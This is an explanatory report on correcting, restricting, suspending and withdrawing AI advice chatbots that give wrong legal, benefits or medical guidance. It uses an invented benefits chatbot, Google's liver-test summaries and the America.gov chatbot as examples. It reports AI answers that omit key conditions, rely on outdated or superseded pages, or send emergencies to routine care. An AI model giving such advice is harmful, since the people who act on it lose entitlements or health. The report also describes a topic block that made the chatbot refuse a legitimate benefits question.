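# Suspending, restricting and correcting AI systems that give wrong legal, benefits or medical advice

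## What AI advice systems are and where their errors arise

An advice system is software that tells a person, or an official or clinician helping that person, what a rule, an entitlement or a medical situation requires. Tax agencies use these systems to explain deductions, charities use them to work out who can claim which benefit, and clinics and technology companies use them to answer questions about symptoms. The operator is the body that offers the system to users, and the supplier is the company that builds or hosts the system or the model inside it. New York City, for instance, operated MyCity, a chatbot that advised business owners on city rules.

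When an AI advice system gives wrong guidance, the people in charge can correct it, stop it from answering some questions, suspend it or shut it down permanently. Which of these helps depends on where the error came from, and that depends first on the kind of system.

### Three kinds of system

A benefits calculator runs on fixed rules that people write by turning the law into conditions (if savings exceed the limit, there is no entitlement). The same entries always produce the same result. Errors arise when those people get a condition wrong or leave out a necessary question. According to the tax-law blog Procedurally Taxing, the law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky found that the Interactive Tax Assistant, a question-and-answer tool of the US tax authority, oversimplified the rules, included too few questions and left out legal requirements, so that some answers contradicted the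 law. Chatbots can run on fixed rules too. Canada's tax agency launched one called Charlie in 2020, and the country's Auditor General later tested it with six tax questions. Charlie answered two correctly and other public chatbots answered five, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025), though six questions is a very small test. The agency's call-centre staff did no better. They gave accurate answers to fewer than one in five callers about personal income tax, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025).

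A hospital risk score is a statistical prediction. Its builders fit a formula to the records of past patients, and for a new patient the formula gives a probability, say 8%, that the patient will deteriorate within a day. If the probability reaches a set threshold, the system advises calling a doctor; otherwise, it advises waiting. If a patient with a score of 8% deteriorates, that does not prove the score wrong, since about eight in a hundred such patients are expected to. An error in the score can be seen only across a group of patients, for example when twenty in a hundred with that score deteriorate.

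The newest AI advice systems use a language model, a program that generates text from patterns learned from a very large amount of writing. On its own, a model answers from what it learned in training. An operator who wants answers based on its own rules usually adds retrieval. The software first searches a store of documents, then passes the best passages to the model, which uses them to write an answer. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, works this way.

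### Advice and decision

A decision, such as a benefits office stopping a payment, changes a person's position by itself, while advice has no effect until somebody acts on it. The law provides notice and a right of appeal for many official decisions, but usually neither for advice.

Official advice can have the same effect as a decision because people follow it. Someone who reads on the tax agency's own website that an expense is not deductible will usually not claim it. She loses as much money as if the agency had refused her claim, but there is no letter, no file and nothing to appeal against. She also cannot safely rely on what she read. In The Regulatory Review's *Redesigning Automated Legal Guidance*, Blank and Osofsky found that US federal agencies gave users few or no warnings that they could not rely on automated guidance as a legal matter. This is hardest on people who cannot pay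 a lawyer to check the advice.

Something similar can happen when the advice goes to a professional. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial in 2025, compared clinical officers who had help from a language model with colleagues who did not, across 9,347 patient encounters. The officer formally makes the decision, but how much of it stays with the officer depends on how often he or she is willing, and has the time, to depart from the model's suggestions.

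### The parts of a retrieval chatbot

A retrieval chatbot has six parts. An error can arise in any of them while the other five work as designed, so each part is a place to intervene. The benefits rules below are made up.

Errors can start in the source documents, the pages of rules that the operator has loaded into the system. Suppose a government raises the savings limit for a benefit from 6,000 to 10,000 in April, but the system still holds the March page. It will give the wrong limit however good the model is. *Creating a Taxonomy for Retrieval Augmented Generation Applications* (2024) notes that many systems draw on a static database, which somebody has to index again after a change. Updating the public web page therefore does not necessarily update the chatbot.

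In the next step, retrieval, the software searches documents that it has already split into passages. It has converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and it picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Splitting the documents can itself cause errors. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, give the example of a question about why the Philippines has so many typhoons. The search missed the passage with the answer because it referred to "the country" without naming it. A search can miss an exception to a benefits rule in the same way if the passage says "this payment" without naming the benefit.

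The model then writes the answer, and it can misread good passages. Leung and colleagues built a system that, when asked about two defendants' sentences, gave one man's sentence correctly but reported only a right to appeal for the other. A benefits chatbot might give a single claimant the savings limit for couples.

With every question, the model receives the operator's standing instructions on tone, length and scope. An instruction to answer in two short sentences will tend to make the model leave out an exception that matters. Official guidance had this weakness before language models. In *Simplexity*, Blank and Osofsky (2025) use the title word for clear and simple explanations of the law that do not point out its underlying complexity.

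Filters are separate checks that block certain questions or answers. If a woman mentions that she has left a violent partner and asks about emergency payments, a filter against violent content may block her question. The system tells her nothing false, but without an answer she may miss a deadline.

The last component is the interface, meaning what users can type and see. If the phone version collapses everything after the first line of an answer, it may hide the condition that makes that line true.

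It is hard to know how errors divide among all six parts in a live public service. Leung and colleagues measured the middle of the chain by putting 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine to their own retrieval system. An automatic check marked 27% of the answers as wrong. They then traced 377 confirmed errors by hand to the earliest stage that had gone wrong. By their count, 284 of these (three quarters) arose before the model began writing, while the system was cutting, searching or ranking passages. Outright fabrication, which gets most of the publicity, was the main fault in only about 4% of the wrong answers, though that count came from an automatic classifier that often disagreed with the human annotators. The study left out faults in the documents themselves and did not treat instructions, filters or the interface as stages.

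In the same study, the researchers then changed how the software split the documents and passed more passages to the model. Errors fell from 832 to 534. Nearly all of the drop came from the stages they had changed, while the model's own errors stayed about level. An operator who had bought a better model instead would probably have left most of the errors in place.

Testing before launch does not find all of these errors. In *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) drew on three systems in research, education and biomedicine to conclude that validating such a system is only feasible during operation. If they are right, users will encounter some errors before developers do.

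### What counts as an error

Many wrong answers do no harm, but an error is serious if acting on the answer would lead a user to break the law, lose money or an entitlement, or come to physical harm. An error can therefore be classed as serious before anyone has been harmed. Telegraph India's *Do you use AI for medical advice, health research?* reports that a BMJ Open study of five public chatbots used a similar test, counting an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay user to ineffective treatment or to harm. Almost half of the answers were problematic. However, the study used prompts worded to push the chatbots towards misinformation, so the figure does not describe ordinary use.

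An error is documented when somebody has recorded the question, the system's answer, the correct answer and the source for the correct answer, so that others can check it. A documented error isn't necessarily serious, and serious errors can go undocumented. Many complaints lack one of the four items, most often the system's exact answer, which the operator may not be able to supply later. Blank and Osofsky found no US federal agency that published an archive of the changes to its automated guidance.

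Answers also go wrong in different ways. Suppose the benefit with the savings limit of 10,000 lets pensioners hold 16,000 and gives the office discretion in hardship cases. "There is no savings limit" is false. "The limit is 6,000" is outdated. "The limit is 10,000" is true as the general rule, but it is incomplete when said to a pensioner with 12,000 in the bank, who then misses out on the benefit. "You will certainly be refused" is overconfident when said to a claimant in hardship, because the office could still grant the claim.

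Incomplete answers deserve more attention because a reviewer who checks each sentence against the source will pass them. In medicine, they may be the larger danger. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested AI recommendations on cases that primary-care doctors had referred to specialists, and counted harm from omissions as well as from statements. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) reports that those recommendations carried a potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and that omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. All six models tested in *IatroBench* (2026) also scored higher for harm by omission than for harm by commission, although a language model did the scoring.

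### Errors that do not repeat

If a benefits calculator gives a wrong result, an official can enter the same facts again and get the same result, so one demonstration is enough to show the error. A language model given the same facts again may answer correctly.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, measured how often models give different answers to the same question. They took 500 US appeal cases on which the judges had split, reduced each to a short question about which of two parties should win, and put every question 20 times, word for word, to three leading models of 2024. Even with the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, set to zero, Claude 3.5 named different winners on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. The cause is uncertain but may be small differences in arithmetic between the suppliers'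 servers. The cases were chosen to be hard, and the models are now old. Answers to questions that a benefits manual settles should vary less. But real users word the same question differently, and two wordings can draw different answers even when the system has retrieved the same documents for both, according to *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025).

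If a system gives a wrong answer in a share *p* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing the error at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an error that occurs one time in ten, a single retest will miss it 90% of the time. Twenty retests will catch it with a probability of 88%, and it takes 29 to reach 95%. An operator who closes a complaint after asking the question once and getting a correct answer has learned very little about whether the error will recur. Some errors are true one-offs, but it takes many attempts to distinguish them from an error that will affect one in ten people who ask.

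### When the error lies in the exchange

All of this assumes that the user asks a proper question and understands the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised University of Oxford study that tested this assumption with 1,298 people in Britain. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a sensible person should consider. Participants worked through scenarios as if they were the patient. Three groups each had a language model to consult (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses between August and October 2024.

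When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People who consulted the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group was significantly better than these people at identifying conditions and about as good at choosing the right action.

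In conversation with users, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, partly because users left out information. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the picture. Users then failed to pick the right suggestion from those the models offered, only about a third of which were correct. Two users described the same bleeding on the brain in nearly the same words but received different advice, according to a Reuters account carried by Newsmax in *Study* (2026). The model told the one who wrote of the "worst headache ever" to go to hospital, and the one who wrote of a "terrible" headache to lie down in a dark room.

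The finding is strongest for naming conditions. Even with no user involved, the models were wrong about what to do in more than four cases out of ten, so the exchange with users cannot explain all of those errors. The scenarios were also invented, and people may describe their own pain better than a stranger's. An OpenAI spokesperson told CNA, for *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, that current models answer health questions significantly better than the one in the study. But a researcher on the study says in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that triage studies with newer versions suggest the same problems. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) offers some support for this, citing a test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, sent more than half of the emergencies to a check-up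 within a day or two instead of the emergency department. However, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of such results to how researchers set up the test. It is unclear how far the gap has narrowed.

A tester who types in complete, well-ordered facts may never see the failures that ordinary users encounter. A record that keeps only the last question and answer may leave out the turn where the error arose, so operators should keep the whole exchange.

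### The example chatbot

Operators seldom publish the numbers needed to work through a response to errors, so the example here is an invented chatbot that advises people on benefits. It gives 10,000 answers a week, and staff review 200 of them. Normally 1% of its answers contain a serious error, but after a fault this rises to 3%. All four figures were made up to keep the arithmetic easy and don't describe any actual system.

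These figures mean 100 serious errors in a normal week and 300 in a week with the fault. If staff pick the 200 answers at random and recognise every serious error among them, they will find an average of two in a normal week and six in a week with the fault. In the week with the fault, the other 294 serious errors reach users without staff having checked them.

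## Correction, restriction, suspension and withdrawal

Once the staff who run the example chatbot have found the fault, they have four possible responses. A correction changes the system so that it answers the same question correctly. A restriction stops it from answering some questions, serving some users or acting without human review, while the rest of the service continues. A suspension takes the whole system out of use but allows for its return. A withdrawal takes the system out of use with no plan to bring it back.

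A headline that a company has "pulled" an AI feature could mean a restriction, a suspension or a withdrawal. These differ in what the next person with the same question sees, how much of the service changes, how fast the change takes effect and whether the operator can undo it. The table also covers warnings because they are the easiest thing to add after a complaint. The times are rough estimates and depend on what the operator has prepared.

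| Response | What the next person who asks sees | How much of the service changes | How fast it takes effect | Can the operator undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | The same answer, with a caution | None of the answers | Minutes to hours | Yes |
| Correction | The right answer | One answer or many, depending on the part that changes | Hours for a source page, weeks or more for a model | Usually, if the old version still exists |
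| Restriction | No answer, or one that a person has checked | Some questions, users or uses | Minutes to hours, if the control already exists | Yes |
| Suspension | No answer | All of it | Minutes, if there is an off switch | Yes |
| Withdrawal | No answer | All of it | As fast as a suspension, though an operator may give notice | Only by launching the service again |

Only correction reliably gives users the right answer, but it is usually the slowest response because someone must first find the cause and the change may affect other answers. Retraining, for example, can make a model worse. The responses therefore work best in sequence. An operator can block questions on the affected subject within an hour, correct the fault over the following week, and lift the block after asking the system the question enough times to trust its answer.

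A suspension differs from a withdrawal in that the operator keeps the staff, contract and data needed to restore the system. Users cannot tell the two apart, because both leave them without an answer. If nobody sets conditions for restoring the system, a suspension can become a withdrawal without anyone deciding that it should.

Withdrawing a service does not prove that it was faulty. In 2025 Google launched "What People Suggest", a search feature that gathered health tips from people without medical training, such as how people with arthritis exercise, according to BGR's *AI Overviews Will Show Even More Health Info In Google Search*. Google switched it off without notice in early 2026. The company said it wanted a simpler search page and denied that quality or safety was the reason, The Insider's *Google отключила функцию поиска с использованием ИИ* reports.

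### Why a warning changes no answer

North Dakota put a chatbot called Dakota BOT on its main government website in 2026. The state encourages users to double-check its answers, according to Prairie Public's *North Dakota's government website launches site-wide chatbot* (2026). New York's MyCity also carried disclaimers.

A general warning is the same on every answer. In a week with the fault, the example chatbot would show it with 9,700 answers that contain no serious error and 300 that do, and a reader couldn't tell from the warning which kind she had. If one in five of the readers with a seriously wrong answer checked the official page and found the mistake (an invented figure, like the rest of the example), 240 people would still have wrong advice. A reader who checks every answer also does the work the chatbot was supposed to save her.

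Warnings may still make some people more careful. Pat Pataranutaporn, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in HotNews.ro's *Google, acuzat că pune utilizatorii în pericol* that warnings interrupt automatic trust and prompt people to read more critically. This is plausible, but it is an expert's judgement and doesn't show how many people a warning stops.

People also have to see the warning. The same article describes a Guardian investigation into AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's language model writes above ordinary search results. The health disclaimer appeared only after the user pressed "Show more", and then at the end, in smaller and paler type. Google did not deny this, but said that the summaries themselves often advise people to seek medical care where appropriate. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews*,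 reported in October that even the words "AI Overview" had disappeared from above some desktop results, although they still appeared in the mobile version.

A specific notice, such as "Our answers about savings limits may be out of date", is more useful because readers learn which answers to distrust. But an operator who knows which subject is affected can usually stop the system from answering questions about it instead.

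### Ways to restrict a system

The narrowest restriction blocks particular wordings of a question. The software compares the user's question with a list of forbidden wordings and gives no answer if it finds a match. Staff can add a wording in minutes and almost nobody else notices, but people can get past the block by rewording their questions.

A block on a topic covers more. A separate program, or the model under an instruction from the operator, identifies questions on a subject such as savings or elections. Subjects have no sharp borders, so the block will refuse some harmless questions and let some dangerous ones through. The operator can also screen the answers and stop any that give the savings limit as 6,000. This catches wrong answers to questions that nobody foresaw, but it can miss an answer that tells a man with 8,000 that he has too much without stating the limit.

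An operator can instead limit who uses the system or where. It might close the chatbot to the public and keep it for trained benefits advisers, who are more likely to spot a mistake. The chatbot would still give the same wrong answers, and a busy adviser may not check them. Everybody else would lose the service, including the people whose questions it answered well.

Under human review, a member of staff approves each answer before the user sees it. If each check takes five minutes, checking the example chatbot's 10,000 weekly answers would take 833 hours, the work of about 22 full-time staff. Reviewing only one subject is more realistic, because 800 answers a week would take about 67 hours, less than two full-time posts. Users would have to wait for approval, and a chatbot is particularly useful when the office is closed. North Dakota's officials mention after-hours help as one of the benefits.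 Reviewers also miss errors, especially omissions.

A rollback, meaning a return to an earlier version, belongs with restrictions because staff can use it before they understand the fault. It fits the definition poorly, since the system still answers everyone. It works if the fault arrived with a recent change, such as a new model or a new set of instructions. If the fault arose because nobody updated the documents after the law changed, the earlier version will give the same wrong answer. A rollback also undoes any good corrections made since that version, and the operator can't return to an old model that the supplier no longer offers.

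### Google's liver-test summaries

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that several of Google's AI Overviews on health were misleading. According to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026), one of these, for the search "what is the normal range for liver blood tests", gave a mass of numbers with little context and did not account for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality.

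In The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*, Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a patients' charity, described further faults in the summary. Its numbers might not apply to the reader's own test, and it failed to mention that people with serious liver disease can have normal results. The error was serious even if every number was right for some readers, because someone who was very ill could take the summary as reassurance and miss a follow-up appointment.

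Google stopped showing a summary for this search and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests". Two days after the Guardian reported the removals, Gizmodo tried both searches and got short excerpts from ordinary websites. But The Independent noted that summaries still appeared for "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" (LFT means liver function test). Google said it was reviewing these examples. The reworded searches no longer produced summaries when the news site TechCrunch tried them, according to Tech Times' *Google Removes AI Overviews for Specific Medical Questions Following Reports of Inaccuracies* (2026).

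Even then, the restriction covered only one interface. Hindustan Times' *Google quietly pulls AI summaries for select medical search queries* noted that users could still ask the same questions in AI Mode, a separate part of Google Search that also generates answers.

Google does not comment on individual removals, so outsiders can only guess at how it made the change. The sequence fits a block on particular wordings that Google widened after journalists found more of them, but it could also fit a broader change that took effect in stages. The British Liver Trust (2026) wrote that Google had "adjusted" its summaries, which might even mean that Google corrected them.

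If it was a block on wording, the failure with "lft reference range" was predictable. Suppose the example chatbot still holds the old savings limit of 6,000, and staff block the question in the first complaint, "What is the savings limit?" The next user asks how much she can have in the bank. Another writes that his aunt has left him 8,000 and asks whether his payments will stop. His question contains neither "savings" nor "limit", so the block misses it, but the software searches by closeness of meaning and may well find the same outdated page and give the same wrong advice.

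Blocking one wording of a question can prevent far fewer errors than blocking the whole topic. Suppose 800 of the week's 10,000 questions concern savings, all 200 of the extra serious errors fall among them, and 40 people use the blocked wording. Blocking that wording would prevent about 10 of the 200 errors. Blocking every question about savings would prevent all 200, but it would also refuse nearly 600 people who would have received a sound answer. Suspending the system would also prevent all 200, but it would turn away everyone.

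Google's statement shows why some of the other summaries stayed up. Its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and was supported by high-quality websites. Thubron, in *Google removes AI answers from some medical searches*, adds that Google left up several disputed summaries on cancer and mental health because they linked to reputable sources and told people when to seek expert advice. This reasoning concerns whether a summary's statements are supported, but the charity's main complaint was about what the summary left out. A summary can omit important information even if every statement in it is supported.

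The British Liver Trust says it identified the liver-test problem in early 2025, about a year before the change. It is unclear when Google first learned of the problem. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that harm from such answers leaves no record outside the platform and that users have no channel for reporting it. In this case a charity and a national newspaper reported the problem, but most faulty answers will never get that attention.

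By November 2026 the charity had changed its name to Liver UK and joined Macmillan, Cancer Research UK and others in asking the British government for safety standards, saying there were "no consistent safeguards" for health answers from AI (Liver UK, 2026). The request was about AI tools in general, so it is not evidence of whether Google's liver summaries have improved.

### Correcting America.gov

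The White House launched America.gov, a chatbot meant as a single entry point to federal services, on 29 September 2026. It runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok language models and draws on about 29,000 government websites. The physician Céline Gounder asked it 37 questions, mostly about health, for CBS News' *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. Many answers were good. When she entered chest pain and a numb left arm, the reply began with an instruction to call 911.

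The answer on hepatitis B was wrong. In December 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public-health agency, stopped recommending that every newborn get the vaccine. On 16 March 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts paused that change, restoring the earlier recommendation, and the government appealed. Gounder asked about the vaccine in three different ways, and each time the chatbot directed her to the December 2025 fact sheets without mentioning the court order. A parent who followed this advice might have turned down a recommended vaccine.

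The fault could lie in the model, in the source page or in the rule for choosing between pages. The model looks the least likely, because it seems to have relayed the December fact sheets accurately, and a better model with only those fact sheets would probably give the same answer.

The source page is a stronger candidate. The fact sheets described the CDC's position when they came out, but not the recommendation in force after 16 March. A prominent notice about the court order would have helped the chatbot and anyone who read the fact sheets directly. However, the General Services Administration, which runs the chatbot, does not run the CDC's pages. The health officials who do lost in court and may not want to publicize the order.

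The rule for choosing between pages probably did the most damage. When Gounder asked how the chatbot chooses between pages, it replied that it prefers the agency that runs the programme, and after that "the most recent official source". This reply is generated text and may not describe the software accurately, but it fits all three answers on the vaccine. The rule treats a page's date as a sign that the page is valid, which works when an agency replaces an old page with a new one but fails when a court pauses the new policy and brings back the old one.

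Adding the court order to the chatbot's documents might not be enough. A preference for recent sources would favour the order over the older fact sheets, but a preference for the responsible agency could still put the fact sheets first, because the CDC runs the vaccine schedule. A more reliable correction would record whether each document is in force, paused or replaced, and have the system use only those in force. Somebody would have to keep those records current, since an appeal court could change which documents are in force.

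The chatbot's answer to another of Gounder's questions also supports this approach. It told her that "most" plans in Part D, Medicare's prescription-drug programme, cap insulin at $35 for a month's supply, and that she should look for participating plans. That described a voluntary pilot from 2021, which about 38% of plans joined. A 2022 law extended the cap to all Part D plans. The chatbot relied on information that was too old, having relied on information that was too new when it answered on hepatitis B. A record of which rule is in force would address both errors, whereas telling the chatbot to give more or less weight to recent pages would at best fix one answer and might worsen the other.

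The operator could easily check this diagnosis by giving the model both the fact sheets and the court order and asking about the vaccine a few dozen times. If the answers are correct, the problem is in what the system retrieves or how it ranks the results. If they are wrong, the instructions or the model need to change.

None of this helps when the official source is wrong. In November 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., ordered a change to a CDC page, which now describes the claim that vaccines do not cause autism as not based on evidence. Other CDC pages still report that studies find no link. When asked about vaccines and autism, the chatbot quoted both versions and gave no single federal conclusion. It represented its sources accurately, but the user did not learn what the research shows. In *America.gov*, Moynihan, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan,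 expects the chatbot to become less reliable as the administration changes the websites behind it. If the operator defines a correct answer as one that matches the official page, it will never count an error repeated from that page as a chatbot error.

The White House told CBS News that it would keep updating America.gov to provide accurate information, but did not address the particular answers that Gounder had reported. In FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?*, Mary Bati, chief information officer of the White House studio that built the chatbot, said that it was constantly iterating. She described plans for new services, including a secure login and online passport applications from December, but none for correcting those answers.

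### Restricting America.gov

The same chatbot appears to have changed much more quickly in another area. On launch day, it told a user who asked about widespread fraud in the 2020 presidential election that official assessments had found none large enough to change the outcome. This contradicted President Trump's false claim that he won. The next day, it answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections", according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

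The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies* gives more examples. In one, a user asked how many people would lose Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and other services because of the president's budget law. The chatbot first cited an estimate by the Congressional Budget Office, Congress's forecasting body, that 10.4 million people would lose health insurance by 2034. A day later it declined to estimate how legislation would affect Medicaid or other benefits. Whatever the purpose of the change, a block on politics had stopped a chatbot meant to help people with federal benefits from answering a question about them, which is the usual weakness of topic blocks.

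The evidence for a deliberate change is good but indirect. The chatbot began refusing questions about elections, Medicaid, household incomes and foreign aid with the same phrase, "I do not provide political commentary", which suggests a new instruction or filter. A single new answer would prove little, since a language model's answers vary anyway. The reports conflict on one subject. The Straits Times found that the chatbot still contradicted the president's claim about record inflation on 30 September, while a CNN reporter quoted by The New Republic got a refusal the same day. Differences in wording or timing, or chance, could explain the conflict.

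The reporters observed that the chatbot's answers changed. One can reasonably infer that somebody in the government ordered the change, though The Straits Times said it was unclear whether the administration had adjusted the settings at all. The New Republic's headline presents a further inference as fact, that the aim was to protect the president. The operator of a service website could also have an ordinary reason to keep it out of party politics. Asking the chatbot political questions whose accurate answers favour the president could help tell these motives apart. If it refused those as well, the neutral explanation would become more plausible.

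Neither report documents an error in the answers that disappeared, and the original answer about the 2020 election was correct. The definition of a restriction doesn't require the blocked answer to be wrong. A control that stops dangerous advice within minutes can block accurate advice as quickly, and the user sees a polite refusal in both cases. A public log with the date, scope and reason for each restriction would let outsiders tell whether it blocked dangerous or accurate advice.

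The only response to the hepatitis B answer, which Gounder had checked against a court order, was a general promise of updates. The election answer was correct but was gone within a day. Moynihan tried the chatbot about a week after the launch and found it basically reliable, though it still would not comment on some political matters.

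## What evidence should trigger a response

A trigger is an observation or measured limit, set in advance, that requires a stated response. It specifies the quantity observed, the limit, the time allowed and the response required. The operator therefore decides how to respond to an error before anyone reports it, whereas the White House made only a general promise of updates. The operator of the example chatbot might adopt these three triggers.

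| Quantity observed | Limit | Time allowed | Response required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that could lead to a death | One credible report | One hour | Block the topic |
| Serious errors among reviewed answers | A test score of 4.5 (worked out below) | One working day | Close the chatbot to everyone except trained advisers |
| Share of questions that get no answer | Twice the usual share | Two working days | Staff read 100 of the affected exchanges |

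An operator can keep a promise to "act if accuracy becomes unacceptable" without ever doing anything, because the promise specifies a quantity but leaves the other three parts open. The time allowed is the easiest part to forget. The faulty example chatbot makes about 43 serious errors a day, so an operator that takes a week to arrange a meeting lets through about 300. If the evidence is too weak to justify taking anything away from users, the response can be an investigation, as in the last row.

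### One answer or a rate

One documented error in a benefits calculator is enough to act on, because the calculator will repeat it. A hospital risk score can be shown to be wrong only by a rate across many patients. Language models need both kinds of trigger, because only some of their errors recur.

If the operator of the example chatbot suspended it after any serious error, it would do so in 87% of normal weeks, because a sample of 200 answers contains at least one serious error that often when the rate is 1%. A single-event trigger therefore needs a narrow definition and usually a narrow response. It suits an answer that could kill, such as advice to stay at home with crushing chest pain. Someone might die if the operator waited for a second case, while blocking the topic for a day does little harm if users see an emergency number instead.

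One credible report of such an answer should be enough to trigger a response. An operator who insists on reproducing the error first may wait a long time, because it may not recur on a retest. The stored exchange is enough evidence that the error happened.

A rate trigger suits errors that are always present at some level, and responses that affect every user. It is nearly useless for catching rare answers that could kill someone. If one answer in 100,000 were that dangerous, the example chatbot would give one every ten weeks, but staff who review 2% of its answers would see one about every ten years. Most of the evidence for single-event triggers therefore has to come from outside the reviewed sample.

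### Sources of evidence

Expert review gives the most direct evidence, because a person who knows the rules compares each answer with its source, but it often covers only a small share of answers. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that staff scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers in the larger pilot, while users asked 23,838 questions. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the British campaign group Open Rights Group, found that Home Office experts had checked only 0.3% of the AI-written summaries of asylum cases from April to July. Spot checks still showed higher error rates than the pilot had, so even a small sample can reveal a problem.

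A second language model can grade far more answers than people can. Suppose a grader flags 90% of the example chatbot's serious errors and wrongly flags 5% of its other answers (both figures are invented). In a normal week it would flag 585 answers, only 90 of them serious errors, so a single flag isn't enough reason to suspend the chatbot. In a week with the fault it would flag 755. The increase of 170 is about seven times the usual weekly variation. A mediocre grader that checks every answer can therefore reveal a fault sooner than good reviewers who check 2% of them.

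This works only if the grader's error rate stays steady. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that grading models also need validation and continuing oversight. A grader that compares answers with the pages the chatbot retrieved will approve every answer based on an outdated page, and tuning the grader cannot fix this.

Users can complain about a wrong answer only if they realise it was wrong. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the Open Data Institute, a British research body, put more than 22,000 prompts about public services to popular language models and found that they rarely admitted ignorance. The article also cites the second International AI Safety Report, which found that people follow wrong automated advice because they overlook signs of error or trust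 the system above their own judgement. Complaints also under-represent cases where a chatbot wrongly tells someone not to claim a benefit. Someone wrongly told that she can claim finds out when the office refuses her, but if she is told not to claim, she may never learn of the mistake.

Satisfaction surveys are also weak evidence of accuracy. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that nearly 70% of users called the chatbot's 2023 prototype useful, and 73% said the same of the version in the later app pilot. Measured accuracy improved far more between the earliest and latest benchmarks. The surveys covered different users, and the 73% seems to rest on only 45 responses, but the results give little reason to think that users notice accuracy.

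Outside testers supply documented errors and often know the subject better than the operator does. They tend to pick questions where they expect trouble, so their results are a poor measure of how often ordinary users get a wrong answer. Large tests such as the Open Data Institute's avoid this problem, but they use models without any operator's documents and instructions.

Incident reports come from clinicians or advisers who have seen somebody harmed or nearly harmed. They are the best evidence of how severe an error is, but they arrive after other kinds of evidence. Somebody must also connect the harm with the AI system's answer, which is difficult if the patient never mentions having asked a chatbot.

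Indirect signs are easy to collect and available immediately. Software can track the number of questions and refusals, response times and the length of answers without checking whether any answer is right. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Alerts*, an October 2024 page for its engineers that is marked as possibly out of date, lists alerts for server errors, slow responses, heavy load and approaching the model supplier's usage limits. None of these alerts would detect a wrong savings limit in an otherwise normal response.

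### Degradation with and without known answers

Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, express the difference between direct and indirect evidence in two formulas. If reviewers know the correct answers, a system has degraded when

m(f; Dₜ) < m(f; D_val) − δₘ

Here f is the system and m is a measure of performance, such as the share of answers without a serious error. Dₜ is a recent set of cases with correct answers, D_val is the baseline set, and δₘ is the drop the operator will tolerate. If the example chatbot scored 99% at the start and the operator tolerates a drop of one percentage point, a score below 98% counts as degradation.

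If nobody knows the correct answers, the operator can only compare recent outputs with earlier ones:

δ(P(Oₜ), P(Oₜ₀)) > ε

P(Oₜ) is the current distribution of outputs, P(Oₜ₀) is the distribution at an earlier time, δ measures the distance between them, and ε is the limit. Suppose the chatbot used to tell 40% of users that they qualified for a benefit, 40% that they didn't and 20% that it depended. This week the shares are 30%, 50% and 20%. One common measure adds up the sizes of the differences and halves the total, which gives 0.10, so a limit of 0.05 would produce a signal.

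That signal shows a change, which may be harmless, such as more people who don't qualify asking this week. The formula can also miss a serious fault. If the savings limit changes and a chatbot still holds the old page, its answers stay the same but some are now wrong. Guan and colleagues call this concept shift, and their example is an updated clinical guideline that changes the right label for the same patient. The best protection is to make a change in the law itself a trigger, so that staff retest the questions that depend on it before it takes effect.

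Neither formula allows for chance. In a sample of 200 answers, a score below 98% means five or more serious errors, and the example chatbot would make that many in about one normal week in twenty. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating each check as a formal test. The operator starts by assuming that performance has fallen by no more than a tolerated amount, τ, and rejects this assumption only when the evidence passes a critical value, chosen so that the probability of a false alarm is known in advance. The operator should also know the probability of missing a real decline.

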